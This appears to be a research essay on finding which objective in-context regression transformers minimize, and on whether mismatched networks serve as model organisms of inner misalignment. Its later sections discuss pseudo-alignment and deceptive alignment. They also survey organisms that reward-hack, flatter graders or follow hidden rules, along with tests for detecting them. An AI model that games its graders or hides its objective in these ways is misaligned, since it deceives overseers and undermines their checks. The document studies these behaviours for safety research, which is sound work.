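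The same paper shows that transformers can match a predictor in training but not on new data. Its transformers also estimated the noise level, and on the training distribution they behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal predictor. The researchers then moved the noise far outside the training range and compared the transformers with that same predictor, which kept its training prior even though it was now wrong. As examples accumulated, the predictor's estimates approached the true noise level but the transformers' estimates departed from it, so the transformers were not applying the predictor's rule to the new data.

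Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a bound that keeps the two sources of error apart. One term is twice the error that the posterior mean, computed with the training prior, makes on the test tasks. The other limits the damage from the network's failure to match that posterior mean, and it is proportional to

√((χ² + 1)E),

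where E is the network's excess loss in training and χ² measures how far the test distribution is from the training prior. With enough capacity and data, E can become arbitrarily small. But for Gaussian tasks in 8 dimensions, moving the centre by half a standard deviation in every coordinate multiplies √E by 2.7, and moving it by two standard deviations multiplies it by about 9 million. The theorem also assumes bounded functions, which Gaussian linear tasks only approximate. In practice it supports small shifts and says almost nothing about large ones.

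An experimenter can separate the two explanations by testing whether one explicit objective quantitatively predicts the network's errors. The experimenter fixes the objective, including its penalty, centre and stored covariance, using only the training distribution, then compares its predictions on the shifted contexts with the network's, one context at a time. Pathak and colleagues compared a transformer with several candidate rules on its training distribution by measuring the average squared distance between their predictions, and the same measure works here. In the stretched two-dimensional example, the stored-covariance objective predicts an error of 36. A network is following that objective if the average squared distance between their predictions is at most 0.5, but not if the distance is 40, even if the network's error is also 36.

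Matching the projection's average error isn't enough to show that a model computes the projection. In Kwon's experiment, a rule that multiplied all of w by 1 − sin θ would have the same average error, r sin²θ, but make different predictions. Comparing individual predictions would distinguish the two rules. So would testing queries that lie entirely inside the training subspace, where the projection makes no error.

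The objective also has to be fixed in advance. Almost any rule of the form v = Γb, with Γ symmetric and positive, minimizes some quadratic expression, so choosing Γ after seeing the failures would prove little. A convincing candidate objective uses the same parameters over a range of shifts. For one linear layer, the predicted error in a direction with test variance s is s(1 − s)², a curve that few accidental failures would follow. The predicted error is 0.125 at s = 0.5, 0 at s = 1, 2 at s = 2 and 36 at s = 4.

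Ridge-like objectives centred on zero can also be checked without knowing the penalty. Their solutions are linear in the labels, so if the inputs stay fixed and two sets of labels are added together, the prediction must be the sum of the two separate predictions. A network that passes this check on training contexts but fails it on shifted ones has stopped following any such objective. The check does not apply to dMMSE, which is not linear in the labels. Increasing the shift in small steps shows how far the candidate objective still predicts the network's outputs, and test tasks beyond that point no longer provide information about the network's inner objective.

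## Measuring which objective the trained network minimizes

A trained network predicts one number for each query. To find out which objective it minimizes, an experimenter must infer the network's fitted weights from many predictions, then infer the penalty from those weights. The procedure has five steps, and the first four require only the network's predictions.

### Step 1: recover the implied weights

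Fix one context and present it repeatedly, each time with a different query. Put the queries into the rows of a matrix Q and the network's predictions into a column p. The implied weight vector is the least-squares fit to those predictions,

v̂ = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀp.

The number of queries should be much larger than d, as it is in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues).

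In the earlier three-example context, a network that computes ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 1.125 for the query (1, 0) and −0.375 for (0, 1). These two predictions are the weights. The query (1, −1) checks whether the network is linear, because any linear rule must predict the difference, 1.5. If the network predicts 1.8 instead, the best linear fit to the three predictions becomes (1.225, −0.475), which is off by 0.1 on each. These errors measure how far the network is from applying any single weight vector, so they belong in the results alongside v̂.

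Another way to get the weights is to differentiate the prediction with respect to the query, which gives what von Oswald and colleagues call the sensitivity. For a linear rule, the sensitivity equals the weight vector at every query.

### Step 2: compare the network with reference rules

Akyürek and colleagues define two distances between prediction rules A and B. The squared prediction difference is

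SPD(A, B) = E[(A's prediction − B's prediction)²],

averaged over contexts and queries. The implicit linear weight difference is

ILWD(A, B) = E‖v̂_A − v̂_B‖²,

where v̂_A and v̂_B are the implied weights from step 1. For a rule such as ridge regression, whose weights are available from a formula, they use the exact weights.

The SPD and ILWD between two linear rules are equal when the queries have identity covariance. In the three-example context, least squares and ridge are 1.16 apart by both measures. Any nonlinear part of the network's predictions adds to the SPD but not to the ILWD, so comparing the two shows how large that part is.

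On noiseless problems, Akyürek and colleagues found that the network closely matched least squares on both distances, while nearest-neighbour averages and single gradient steps fitted clearly worse. The network's distance from its nearest candidate has to be well below the distance between the candidates, so whether their figure of 0.01 per dimension is small enough depends on which candidates are compared. With 16 examples, τ² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and XᵀX = nI, ridge rules with λ = 0.25 and λ = 4 are 0.035 apart per dimension, but those with λ = 0.25 and λ = 1 are only 0.002 apart.

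Fu and colleagues instead measure the cosine similarity between two rules' errors or between their implied weights. This is a poor way to measure λ because cosine similarity ignores length, and changing the penalty mostly changes length. If XᵀX = nI, the implied weights of ridge regression and least squares have a cosine similarity of 1 for any penalty. Even in the three-example context the cosine is 0.99, although the least-squares solution is almost twice as long. This does not undermine the results of Fu's group, who wanted to compare speeds of convergence and saw the same pattern with ordinary distances.

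### Step 3: fit the penalty

The simplest contexts for this step have XᵀX = nI. To construct one, take a random matrix with n rows and d orthonormal columns and multiply it by √n. The observed shrinkage is

s = v̂·v_LS / ‖v_LS‖²,

where v_LS is the least-squares solution. Ridge regression has s = n/(n + λ), and solving for the penalty gives

λ = n(1 − s)/s.

A network that keeps 0.8 of the least-squares solution with 16 examples therefore has λ = 4.

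Small penalties are hard to measure this way. For λ = 0.25 and n = 16 examples, the true shrinkage is 0.985, and an error of 0.01 in either direction gives estimates of λ from 0.09 to 0.42. With n = 8, the same error gives estimates from 0.17 to 0.34. For λ = 4 and n = 16, the same error changes the estimate by only about 0.25.

Ordinary contexts allow a more informative test. At the minimum of the ridge objective the gradient is zero, so

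Xᵀ(y − Xv̂) = λv̂.

The experimenter can compute the left side from the context and the implied weights v̂. If the network minimizes a ridge objective, the left side points in the same direction as v̂, and its length divided by the length of v̂ is the penalty λ. In the three-example context, the ridge solution leaves residuals of 1.875, 0.375 and −0.75. Multiplying them by Xᵀ gives (1.125, −0.375), which equals v̂, so λ = 1. One gradient step with η = 0.25 gives the weights (0.75, 0) and a left side of (1.5, −0.75). These two vectors are not parallel, so no ridge penalty would produce those weights.

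If the objective shrinks towards a centre μ, the right side becomes λ(v̂ − μ), and a straight-line fit over many contexts recovers both λ and μ. However, multiplying by XᵀX magnifies errors in v̂ by a factor of about n. A more robust method is to compute ridge predictions on a fine grid of penalties and choose the penalty whose predictions have the lowest SPD from the network's. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the contexts gives a margin of error.

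### Step 4: predict contexts that played no part in the fit

With all its parameters fixed, the fitted objective has to predict the network's behaviour at other context lengths and noise levels, as well as on the shifted test tasks.

Ridge regression with λ = 4 keeps 0.67 of the least-squares solution with 8 examples, 0.8 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. A network that keeps 0.8 at all three lengths is multiplying the least-squares solution by a constant, so its effective ridge penalty grows with the number of examples. A test at n = 16 alone would not have shown this difference, because both methods keep 0.8 there.

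Changing only the label noise also distinguishes a network with a fixed penalty of 4 from one that estimates the noise well. At n = 16, the fixed-penalty network keeps 0.8 of the least-squares estimate whether the noise variance is 0.25 or 4, while the other keeps 0.985 at a variance of 0.25 and 0.8 at a variance of 4.

### Why predictions leave several candidates standing

For many contexts, an experimenter can't tell two penalties apart no matter how many queries they use. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predictions of ridge regression with λ = 0.25 and λ = 4, for d = 8, τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The inputs are spread as evenly as possible. The first row uses 4 orthogonal inputs of squared length 8, and the rows with 8 or more examples use inputs with XᵀX = nI.

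| Examples | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 0.02 |

The difference is largest when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Contexts with fewer examples than dimensions are also useful because the examples alone don't determine the weights, so the network's solution depends on the penalty and its centre.

Unequal input directions make the two penalties even easier to tell apart. A direction in which XᵀX has eigenvalue 16 contributes 0.035 to the difference between the penalties, while one with eigenvalue 0.65 contributes 0.47. The evenly spread contexts of step 3 simplify the arithmetic but have no directions with such small eigenvalues.

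They also can't separate a penalty from early stopping, the problem raised earlier for shallow networks. A shrinkage of 0.8 with 16 examples could come from ridge with λ = 4 or from one gradient step with η = 0.05. The two differ in a context where XᵀX has eigenvalue 16 in one direction and 2 in another. Ridge with λ = 4 recovers 0.8 in the strong direction and 0.33 in the weak one. Gradient descent that recovers 0.8 in the strong direction recovers only 0.10 to 0.18 in the weak one, depending on the number of steps. Random Gaussian contexts with 16 examples in 8 dimensions have eigenvalues from roughly 1.4 to 47, so this test doesn't require unusual inputs.

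The test has to compare several contexts with different eigenvalues of XᵀX, because a single context cannot rule out a penalty that can differ between directions. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that gradient descent from zero, stopped at any step and with any learning rate schedule, exactly solves a generalized ridge problem with such a penalty. That penalty depends on the eigenvalues of XᵀX, and therefore on the context's inputs, while a true ridge penalty does not.

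Average loss is even less useful for telling early-stopped gradient descent apart from ridge regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, stopped at time t, has at most 1.69 times the estimation risk of ridge regression with penalty 1/t, whatever the inputs.

Even a perfect measurement of λ gives only the ratio σ²/τ². A network that also outputs its uncertainty could reveal the two variances separately, because multiplying both by four leaves λ unchanged but quadruples the label's variance.

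### Step 5: look inside the network

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from each layer's activations in a frozen network that solved 4-dimensional problems. Each probe used attention to select which tokens to read. The probes recovered Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12, but could not recover either accurately from the input layer. This order makes sense because a fitting rule needs Xᵀy to compute the weights.

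Small two-layer probes did better than linear ones, so the transformer stores both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built constructions. The control was a transformer trained on labels that always came from the same weight vector, so it had nothing to learn from the context. Probes on the control were significantly worse at recovering the moments, which makes it less likely that the probes computed the moments entirely by themselves.

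These results provide little evidence about the penalty. Gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed-form solution all use Xᵀy. When XᵀX = nI, the ridge solution is also a multiple of the least-squares solution, so a probe recovers both equally well.

A better target contains λ itself. In their study of sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes to recover

(SSᵀ + (1/λ)I)⁻¹s_t,

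where s_t is the current element and the columns of S are earlier ones. (In their notation, 1/λ is the strength of the penalty.) The product includes the inverse matrix that ridge regression needs. Probe accuracy improved with depth and context length, both in linear attention networks and in full transformers with softmax. Repeating this probe with several penalties, on contexts with unequal directions, would connect the internal evidence to the fitted λ.

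A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. Interventions can test whether the network uses it by changing its activations and measuring the effect on its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations during a forward pass, for example with those from another input. Subspace patching replaces only the component of the activations thought to encode a particular feature.

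An experimenter could run the network on two contexts with the same inputs but different labels, and copy the component that encodes Xᵀy from one run into the other. If the network computes ridge regression from Xᵀy, the implied weights should change by (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ times the difference between the two Xᵀy vectors. The experimenter can calculate this change in advance, so a different result would be evidence that the network isn't computing ridge regression this way.

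Published interventions come close to this without measuring a penalty:

- von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer and then applied it repeatedly. After they damped the updates by a factor of 0.75, its loss fell exactly as it did under repeated gradient descent, although training had used the layer only once.
- In sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs. When the inputs had enough dimensions, this barely changed the loss from the second layer onwards. The first layer, which joins neighbouring tokens into pairs, did not survive the replacement.
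- *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) averages activations over the examples in a context to get one representation of the task, for use in patching. In its sparse regression problems, the network changed from fitting all the dimensions to fitting only the relevant ones, and its task representations changed at the same time.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

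The best-known dispute about these networks is over which algorithm they implement. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that they learn in context by gradient descent. The evidence is very strong for one linear layer, where the trained weights match weights constructed by hand to perform a gradient descent step. Deeper linear networks beat plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but match GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs to make their variance more even across directions. For five layers, the match required tuning 10 parameters. The match was weaker for softmax networks.

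Fu and colleagues argue for a second-order method, one that corrects for the curvature of the loss. Their main candidate, iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by the update

M ← 2M − MSM.

Each update squares the fraction of the least-squares solution that is still missing in a given direction. If 0.9 is missing, three updates reduce it to 0.43 and six reduce it to 0.001. Gradient descent that starts with a missing fraction of 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 at each step needs 8 and 64 steps to reach the same values.

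They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless 20-dimensional problems, then retrained only the final readout for every layer to get a prediction at each depth. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more updates of Newton's method. Gradient descent took exponentially more steps to match the same layers. In a harder test, half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the rest, and the directions changed from sequence to sequence. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to match the transformer, while Newton's method still needed 21, as it had on evenly spread inputs.

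This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in deep softmax networks. It does not single out Newton's method, and Fu's group do not claim that it does, because BFGS, another second-order method, fitted similarly. Their construction performs one Newton update per layer, but the trained layers progressed about three times as fast. The two camps' explanations are also closer than they were, because GD++ can converge as fast as Newton's method.

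Both methods converge to the same minimizer, which is the ridge solution if λI is added to XᵀX, so two networks could use different algorithms and still minimize the same inner objective. The algorithm affects the measured penalty only if the network stops before converging, because it then shrinks weak directions too much, by an amount that depends on the method.

### The case against internal gradient descent

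Blaine's forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* questions whether the evidence shows gradient descent, since two models can have the same loss and make the same predictions without running the same algorithm. Blaine accepts the one-layer result, where the sensitivities of the network and of gradient descent have a cosine similarity of 1. But one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so it is not very surprising that a linear layer can learn it. In deeper networks and softmax networks, the similarity to gradient descent stays below 1. Blaine also suspects that GD++ fits because it has extra parameters to adjust.

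One commenter replied that GD++ closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression. Another pointed to the tuned lens, a method that trains a separate readout for each layer of a language model. Its predictions improve with depth. Blaine answered that any layered model would show this improvement, because later layers work with more useful features. A single readout that works at every layer would be stronger evidence.

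In the regression experiments, Fu's group retrained the readout for each layer, so better predictions at greater depth are weak evidence of an iterative algorithm. Their stronger evidence is the rate of improvement, which matched one method and not another. Von Oswald and colleagues' later work on sequence prediction partly answers the objection about extra parameters. They tuned k steps of their proposed optimizer for the best performance, not for resemblance to the network, and its error still closely followed that of a transformer with k attention layers.

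The critique therefore weakens the claim about gradient descent more than the claim about the objective. The measurements in steps 1 to 4 do not depend on how the network reaches its answer. The next section discusses the separate question of whether the process should be called an optimizer.

### Failures outside the training distribution

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) challenge the objective more directly in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless 20-dimensional problems whose inputs all lay in a 10-dimensional subspace. The networks did well on new inputs from that subspace and badly on inputs orthogonal to it, where least squares works equally well. Restricting the tasks instead of the inputs gave similar results. For a network trained on restricted tasks, the implied weights had an average length of 0.35 inside the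 training subspace and 0.04 outside it.

If the training tasks never leave a subspace, the network's failure outside it could reflect a learned prior, since the Bayes-optimal predictor also assigns no weight there. If only the inputs are restricted, the task prior is still an ordinary Gaussian and the best rule is still ridge-like. No penalty on the weights explains the failure in that case, but training never required the network to process the missing directions. Hill and colleagues also rule out another simple inner objective by showing that the network doesn't perform least squares on the part of the input inside the subspace.

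Even on the training distribution, there was a gap between the transformer and least squares. Once the examples outnumbered the dimensions, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher, and tripling the training length to 1.5 million steps made no appreciable difference. But with that many noiseless examples, least squares is exact apart from rounding, and the ridge baseline showed the same kind of gap. The result rules out exact least squares but is compatible with a slight penalty or an imprecise solver.

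*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats these results as a counterexample to the idea that good regression performance shows that a network has learned a generalizable procedure. That is fair, but its description of the behaviour as consistent with memorization needs care. Every prompt used new weight vectors, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorizing tasks, although they can store information about the distribution.

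Experimenters can use a network's internal activations to detect when a context is outside the range where the fitted objective applies. Hill and colleagues found that, for familiar prompts, the activations just before the readout varied mainly along the same two directions. They fitted a region to this pattern that should contain 95 per cent of familiar prompts. It contained 94 per cent of held-out prompts from the training subspace but only 19 per cent of those from the orthogonal subspace. Prompts that followed the pattern more closely also had lower loss, with a correlation of −0.56. Discarding the parts of the activations outside the two directions produced a mean squared change of 0.195 in the restricted network's predictions. This is small compared with a label variance of 10, but large enough to hide a difference between two penalties.

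The architecture contributes to such failures too. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) tests a model that represents the task separately from the individual samples. The model outperformed a standard transformer of similar size on regression, including under four distribution shifts, one of which tripled the standard deviation of the queries. If an error disappears when only the architecture changes, it is weak evidence about which objective the training data favour.

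### Telling the symptoms apart

A network with a fixed but wrong penalty passes all the behavioural tests with the same λ. The other cases can produce the same high loss, but the experimenter can distinguish them from this one by varying the noise, the inputs and the length of training.

| Cause | Fitted penalty | Agreement with the closest ridge rule | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrong penalty | The same at every noise level, context length and input direction | Close, including on contexts not used in the fit | Predict new contexts without refitting λ |
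| Adaptive penalty | Rises with the noise in the context | Close at each noise level separately, poor with one λ for all | Keep the inputs and task, and change only the label noise |
| Undertrained network | Drifts from checkpoint to checkpoint, and often differs between directions | Loose even on the training distribution | Train for longer and see whether λ settles and the loss falls |
| Broken computation | No stable value, and sometimes negative | Close on training contexts, poor beyond a certain shift | Check whether predictions are still linear in the query and the labels, and whether a control network trained on the shifted inputs succeeds |

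## Judging whether the result is a model organism of inner misalignment

Whether a mismatched regression network is inner-misaligned depends on what counts as an optimizer. It could be a useful model organism either way, because its usefulness depends on what researchers can learn from it. For example, a network with no goals in any interesting sense could still be a good test for methods that try to read objectives from weights.

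### Search and explicit representation

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system uses in its own search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has a behavioural objective, even if it is as trivial as a bottle cap's, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The penalty λ and centre μ that an experimenter fits to a network's predictions describe its behavioural objective, but they describe a mesa-objective only if the network searches internally and represents the objective explicitly.

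Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them. By that standard, a network that improves a candidate v by gradient descent is also searching. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on sequence prediction do this, and they describe the procedure as a by-product of training that nobody designed.

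A network that evaluates the closed-form solution doesn't search. Iterative Newton is harder to classify because it searches for the inverse of XᵀX + λI but never compares candidate values of v. Two networks could therefore make identical predictions even though only one is a mesa-optimizer.

The requirement that the objective be explicitly represented is also hard to apply. A layer that takes a gradient step on the ridge objective contains the objective's derivative, including λ, but never computes the objective's value. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that this makes it hard to decide whether a given model is one.

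### The dispute over the word "optimizer"

Commenters on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* disagreed about the one-layer result. One, davidad, called it strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another, nostalgebraist, objected that "optimizer" is vacuous for a program that can't adapt to a new objective, because any program maximizes some function if we choose the function afterwards.

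The objection depends on an ambiguity in "implements gradient descent on squared error". The phrase could describe a program that can perform gradient descent on many functions and is given squared error, or a program that computes one fixed function, which happens to equal the gradient step for squared error. The trained layer is the second kind, since it has no mechanism for differentiating other functions.

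One reply is that the 2019 definition doesn't require a replaceable objective. A training program with a hard-coded squared-error objective still searches through network weights, and few people would deny that it is an optimizer.

The objection that the fitted objective is vacuous is too strong. A function chosen afterwards to match a program's outputs predicts nothing new, but a ridge objective with a fixed λ can predict a network's answers on contexts that weren't used in the fit. This only shows that the network has an informative behavioural objective, not that it searches, so the objection is still a good reason not to call a single linear layer a mesa-optimizer.

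A stricter definition would require that the search be retargetable, meaning that someone could give it a different objective and it would pursue that one instead. The layered ridge construction described earlier passes part of this test:

- *A new penalty.* Each layer multiplies v by 1 − ηλ, so changing that one factor in every layer changes the penalty from 0.25 to 4.
- *A new centre.* Adding ηλμ to every update makes the solution shrink towards μ.
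- *A new loss.* For absolute error, each update would need the sign of the residual instead of its size. Linear attention can't compute that, so someone would have to replace the layer.

For a trained network, an experimenter could look for a small edit to the weights or activations that moves the fitted penalty from 0.25 to 4 and keeps the predictions close to the new ridge rule. Such an edit would be good evidence that the network keeps its objective separate from its solver. It is not obvious how small the edit must be, though, because enough changes would produce a different network.

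Another view is that what the objective is about matters more than the definition. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, because these might take extreme actions. Ridge regression scores candidate weights by their size and their fit to a prompt. Nothing that happens after the network outputs its prediction affects the score. In the three-example context, a solver that has reached (1.125, −0.375) cannot lower the objective further, so more computing power or influence would not help it.

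This argument seems right about danger. Regression networks show at most that ordinary training can produce an internal optimization process. They are not evidence that training produces objectives about the state of the world. But the argument doesn't show that "optimizer" is the wrong word. If only systems that plan for real-world consequences counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains the network wouldn't count either.

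### Types of pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ on some data it could receive later. They describe three main types of pseudo-alignment, each with a fairly close counterpart in regression.

*Proxy alignment* means optimizing something that correlates with the base objective in training. One form is side-effect alignment, in which pursuing the mesa-objective happens to improve the base objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot that maximizes how often it sweeps a dusty floor. This cleans the floor until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A network that shrinks its weights towards μ is similar. The shrinkage improves predictions in training because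 the tasks cluster around μ, and it continues when they no longer do. In the other form, instrumental alignment, the system pursues the base objective as a means to its own objective. This form has no counterpart here because a regression network makes no plans.

*Approximate alignment* occurs when the model can't represent the base objective exactly. The clearest case is the single linear layer that fits a straight line to cubic labels, and most networks with too few layers are also examples.

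In *suboptimality alignment*, the system has the wrong objective but performs well in training because it optimizes that objective badly. Early stopping can produce this. Suppose that σ² = 4, τ² = 1 and every training context has XᵀX = 16I. A layer that takes one step on plain least squares with η = 0.05 produces 0.8 times the least-squares solution, exactly as the best ridge rule does, and its error per dimension is 0.200. Applying the layer twice produces 0.96 times the solution and raises the error to 0.232. With many repetitions, the error approaches 0.250. The network therefore predicts worse as it gets better at minimizing its inner objective. Showing this in a trained network would be a striking result.

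Hubinger and colleagues also describe proxy alignment as precomputation. The base optimizer finds useful proxies and stores them, so the mesa-optimizer doesn't have to work them out at run time. This helps only if the relationship between proxy and base objective is stable, and they expect it to be more attractive when run-time computation is resource-intensive. The noise experiments fit this account well. Networks trained at one noise level store a penalty, while flexible networks trained on mixed noise estimate one from the context, but only if they have three or more layers.

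Another informal prediction in "Risks from Learned Optimization" fits the results less well. The paper expected mesa-optimizers to begin as proxy-aligned and perhaps become robustly aligned later. On moderately short task lists, networks instead first approach ridge, which works for new tasks, and then move to dMMSE, which works only for listed ones.

A regression network can't show deceptive alignment. *Deep Learning for Physicists* defines this as a model having its own objective, understanding that it is in training, and acting as if aligned so that training won't modify the objective. A regression network has no information about whether it is in training, and its objective doesn't extend beyond the current prompt.

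### A wrong parameter, a wrong form and a wrong target

The mismatches also differ in what the network gets wrong. With a wrong penalty, the network still minimizes the right kind of objective for the data, but with one incorrect value. A wrong centre biases its predictions towards μ·x_q. In both cases, the prior matters less as the number of examples grows. With a penalty of 4 and 1,000 evenly spread examples, the prior has a weight of only 0.4 per cent in the solution, wherever its centre is.

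A finite task list changes the form of the objective, and more examples in the context don't correct it. Suppose the list contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the true task is (1.5, −0.5). As the context grows, dMMSE's posterior concentrates on (1, 0), the closer of the two. With standard Gaussian inputs, its squared error settles at 0.5. Of the three mismatches, this one is most like the maze agent that walks confidently to the wrong object, though the shifted centre is easier to recognize as a preference for a particular outcome.

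Someone could object that all three are false beliefs rather than different goals. The penalty amounts to a belief about noise, the centre to a belief about where tasks lie, and the list to a belief that no other tasks exist. On this reading, the network's goal is accurate prediction, but its beliefs about the world are wrong.

The same ambiguity affects the maze, where an agent that heads for red things might want doors and believe that they are red. One way to separate belief from goal is to show the agent blue doors, which should change only the belief. A network trained at one noise level keeps its penalty of 4 even when the residuals in the context show that the noise variance is about 0.25, so in that respect the penalty behaves like a goal. A network that estimates the noise revises its penalty, so its penalty behaves like a belief. The test isn't decisive, since a Bayesian who is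 certain of the noise level wouldn't revise its penalty either.

When the task list is long, the network's divergence from the training loss improves its predictions on new tasks. This still counts against inner alignment under the 2019 definition, because it is a gap between the inner and base objectives. For a programmer who wanted a general regression method, however, the base objective was itself slightly wrong because it rewarded knowledge of the list. The gap between the inner and base objectives then partly offsets the gap between the base objective and what the programmer wanted. Presenting such a network as an example of harm would be misleading, but the network is very useful for testing detectors.

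A mismatched regressor is therefore inner-misaligned in a weak, technical sense, provided it reaches its solution by iterative search. The shifted centre and the short task list are the best examples, and both are cases of proxy alignment. None of the networks has the kind of objective that makes inner misalignment a safety concern.

### Standards for a model organism

A model organism's flaw has to be known, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why one organism isn't enough to validate a measurement. Its method is meant to identify which authority a model optimizes for, such as the grader that scores its answers. The researchers trained separate organisms to flatter different authorities and required the method to identify the right one each time. A method that always picked the grader would pass on the organism trained to flatter the grader but fail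 on the others. For the same reason, a test on regression transformers needs networks with several penalties, including some that are wrong for their training data.

A model organism should also perform well in training. Wang and colleagues require that it show the planted behaviour, keep the abilities of its base model and produce natural-looking outputs. They checked 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. On average, these scored 86 per cent of the base model's level on general chat and 47 per cent on the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining the models on preferences between pairs of answers recovered much of the loss. For a regression network, the Bayes gap on the training distribution serves the same purpose, and it is exactly zero when the network predicts as well as the Bayes-optimal predictor.

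Away from the training data, the organism should pursue its other objective competently. Hubinger and colleagues say the worrying case is one in which capabilities generalize but the objective does not. Similarly, in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic recommends one of its own organisms, a language model that exploits the biases of the systems that score it, partly because tests of generalization suggested that the model had internalized this objective. Anthropic adds that the model represents a realistic threat and that testers couldn't expose it through conversation alone.

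Regression networks have a serious weakness as model organisms of inner misalignment. They can't refuse to answer or give a misleading answer, so a few hundred well-chosen queries reveal a network's penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that a model that freely confesses is a poor stand-in for concealed misalignment.

It also matters whether training produced the flaw. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranks demonstrations by realism:

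1. the model misbehaves after explicit training or prompting to do so,
2. the behaviour appears in a setup that makes it likely,
3. it appears under normal training, and
4. it appears even though the training was meant to prevent it.

The proposal recommends starting with heavy "spoonfeeding" and then reducing it. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) sorts organisms by purpose instead. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible for a safety technique, natural ones show how a realistic training process goes wrong, and constructed ones contain the phenomenon because someone put it there. Most mismatched regressors are constructed. Ward recommends building constructed organisms by several independent methods, since a property that appears under all of them is more likely to hold for the real case.

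*on model organisms 1* (2026), a post by a researcher at Arcadia Impact, questions the term "model organism". In biology, a model organism is an ordinary species, such as the mouse, that people study in depth. A mouse strain bred to develop tumours is a disease model, and its tumours may differ from human ones in their causes as well as their details. By this usage, the baseline regression network is the model organism. A network trained without part of the task space is more like a knockout, an animal that lacks one gene, and a network taught to use λ = 4 is a disease model.

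### Dependence on the training recipe

Results should not depend on how someone built the organism, but with language models they often do, as Szablewski and colleagues showed. They trained 61 organisms directly, matched for how often each quirk appeared, and another 96 models to imitate organisms built on a different base model. One of their tools, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), led to the correct quirk in 41 per cent of cases for the directly trained organisms but only 16 per cent for the imitators. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, while changing the base model sometimes changed how the training methods ranked.

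Results also depend on the type of flaw a model organism has. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs for related inputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of it on 108 model organisms. Two versions reduced reward hacking in 80 per cent of runs, but no version reduced sycophancy in more than 42 per cent. A researcher with only reward-hacking organisms would have concluded that the technique was safe. Similarly, a method that can recover a ridge penalty may be unable to recognize a task list.

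A model organism should also survive some further training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued to train two language models on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, one had lost 88 per cent of its planted behaviour. The other, which had first trained on documents about the intended behaviour, had lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run. For a regression network, training on true labels is a harsher test than this because it directly penalizes a wrong λ. Further training on long contexts is a closer equivalent, since λ has little effect on the predictions there.

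Finally, every organism needs a control. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that several published organisms reproduce text from their training data in unrelated conversations. A detector could pick up this text without finding an objective. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics problems. On other questions it did so 10 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent if the training answers also stated the rule. But a control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the rule still gave 62 per cent, which they couldn't explain.

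### Scoring the levers

The table applies these standards to each way of creating a mismatch. "Low training loss" means close to the lowest loss any rule could achieve on the training distribution with true labels. The competence entries refer to moderate shifts.

| Lever | Known objective | Low training loss | Competent elsewhere | Produced by training | Stable across recipes | Control network |
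|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High training noise, low test noise | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only with one training noise level | Trained at the test noise |
| Tasks centred on μ | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Untested | Trained on zero-centred tasks |
| Short task list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on list and schedule | Trained on unlimited tasks |
| Long task list | Yes, approximately | No | Yes | Yes | No, the threshold moves | Trained on a short list |
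| Tasks from a small region | No | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly | Trained on all regions |
| Fixed input covariance | For one linear layer | In long contexts | For one linear layer | Yes | Only with one covariance | Trained on varied covariances |
| Few layers | No | No | Partly | Yes, within the architecture's limits | No | Deeper network |
| Solver with frozen penalty | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, if all scales stay fixed | Same solver with the best penalty |
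| Teacher with wrong penalty | Yes | No | Probably | By a different loss | Probably not after more training | Trained on true labels |

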